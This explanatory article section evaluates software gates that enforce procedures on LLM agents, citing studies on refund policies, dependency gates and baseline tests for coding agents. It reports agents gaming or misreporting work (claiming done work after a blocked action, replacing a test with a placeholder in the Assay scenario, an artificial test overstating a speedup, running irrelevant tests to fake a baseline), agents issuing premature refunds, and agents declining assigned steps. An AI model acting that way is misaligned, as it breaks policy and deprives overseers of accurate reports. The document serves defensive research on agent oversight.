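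### Guidance compared with a gate

Testing agents on the same written procedure with and without a gate shows what the gate adds. Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, using a simulated version of the access controls in Skilder, a product sold by the company they work for.

In one test case, a customer whose service has gone down asks for a refund. The company's policy requires the agent to open a ticket, offer a 30-day extension and, if the customer declines, offer a 50% credit. The agent may issue a refund only after these steps. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, ran the case five times in each setup.

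| Setup | Trials with a premature refund | Trials with a blocked refund | Fully successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools available, policy as guidance | 9 of 30 | – | 20 of 30 |
| All tools available, with a gate | 0 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Skilder, policy as guidance | 5 of 30 | – | 25 of 30 |
| Skilder, with a gate | 0 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

The gate was built to produce those zeros. It is much less clear whether it helps agents finish the job, since they succeeded in seven more trials in one comparison and one fewer in the other. The plain gate, without the rest of Skilder, had the best result.

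In the Skilder setups, agents tried a premature refund in 12 trials with the gate but issued one in only 5 trials without it. The gate does nothing until an agent makes an attempt, so it can't have caused the first attempt. With so few trials, the difference is most likely due to chance.

Agents didn't always recover from a refusal. Skilder's gate blocked a refund in 12 trials, and in 8 of those the agent went on to make a valid one. An agent that can't work out how to continue does no damage, but it leaves the customer without an answer.

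### When the gate is wrong

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, September 2026) compared a gate with several gentler ways of keeping an agent's steps in order. In each test, the agent received a project plan in which some steps depended on others. Over 44 messages, a simulated user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and mentioned finished ones again. The agent passed only if it made no mistakes in the whole conversation.

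| What the agent got | Qwen3-235B, no reasoning before replies | Qwen3-235B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% | 80% |
| An accurate checklist | 55% | 80% |
| An instruction for each message | 84% | 88% |
| The same instruction and a gate | 98% | 95% |

These results are for ten-step plans, and each figure comes from 128 conversations. Reasoning closed most of the gap, so a gate probably adds less for a stronger model. The checklist result suggests that showing an agent "baseline: not done" may not be enough.

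Most of the gate's remaining errors were omitted steps. A model had built the gate's list of dependencies from the written plan and sometimes got one wrong. Across ten sets of runs, Zhang and colleagues traced 35 of 68 omitted steps to the gate refusing a step that was ready. In another 17, the agent declined a step it had been told to do, and in 16 it tried but entered the wrong code.

Small errors in reading the user's requests also lowered the success rate with the gate. With the original wording, the software matched every message to the right step. After another model reworded the requests, the software still matched about 97.7% of messages correctly, but success with the gate fell from 100% to 78%. The agents without a gate or instructions were not affected.

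The agent can also miss a refusal. With the smaller Qwen3.6-35B, the gate refused 86 actions, and in 70 of those cases the agent's reply read as if it had done the work. It found out about the refusal only on the next turn. When the software reported refusals in the same turn, the agent made no such claims in 89 refusals. A coding harness that drops an edit should report it immediately, or the agent may test the unchanged file and draw the wrong conclusion.

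Zhang and colleagues also tried gates on two existing benchmarks. On simulated airline bookings, a gate raised Qwen3-235B's success from 39% to 54% but made no difference to Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely broke the rules even without one. On the other benchmark, where an agent must recognize from free text when to act, a gate lowered Qwen3.6-35B's score from 63% to 55%. The gate blocked about 22 actions per run, 17 of which were correct.

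Software can check whether a baseline exists, so a baseline gate is one of the favourable cases. Whether a task needs a baseline is closer to a judgement. If the shop's website is down, the shop won't want the gate to delay repairs until the harness has timed a page that doesn't load. Like a written rule, the gate needs a list of exceptions, as well as a person who can override it. Zhang and colleagues also suggest automatically checking the rules for signs of a bad translation. Their check flagged every conversation in which the gate had wrongly blocked a step, and in those cases the software could give advice instead of blocking.

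### Making the first step count

If a gate opens after any test run, the agent can run one irrelevant test and start editing, and the record will still show a baseline. None of the trials above tested a baseline gate on coding agents, so nobody knows how often they would do this. The gate can at least require more than a completed command.

For a bug fix, the harness can require a test that fails on the old code. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes a gate that accepts a generated test only if it fails cleanly on the unmodified program. The harness can then save a copy of the test and block the agent from submitting a patch until that test passes with the same command. Together, the two gates require the test to go from failing to passing, so a test that always fails would satisfy only the first.

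In the earlier example of 100 bug reports, the first, stricter gate would block the agent's edits in 44 cases. That would be correct for the 20 stale reports, but the other 24 describe live bugs, so the agent would have to write a better test or ask for help. The looser gate would allow all 44 edits.

Such a gate would also catch some cases where an agent ignores what it has found. In FixedBench, Sonnet 4.6 sometimes edited code that it had already recognised as fixed. The gate would have blocked those edits unless the model had found a failing test for a neighbouring problem, so the harness or a reviewer should still compare the failure message with the bug report.

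An agent can also tamper with the evidence later. *Assay* (2026) includes a scenario in which a script breaks the program, replaces the test that would have caught it with a placeholder, and runs the remaining tests, which pass. A simulated reviewer approves the work without looking, but the gate rejects it because fewer tests ran than in the earlier accepted record and no person had agreed to the removal. All 12 scenarios, including nine attempts to cheat, ended as intended. However, they used scripts in place of agents, and a model might find a trick the designers didn't think of.

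For a timing, the gate can ask for enough runs to detect the improvement the shop cares about. Suppose the page's timings have a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds and the shop wants to detect a saving of 0.1 seconds. With ten runs before and ten after, the standard error of the difference is

0.2 × √(2/10) ≈ 0.09 seconds,

which is nearly as large as the saving. To bring it down to 0.05 seconds, the harness needs 32 runs on each side. It can calculate this from the first ten timings and keep the files locked until it has the rest. The calculation can't show whether the timings measure the right thing. GPT-6 Astra's artificial YAML test, which greatly overstated the speedup, could have passed this gate easily.
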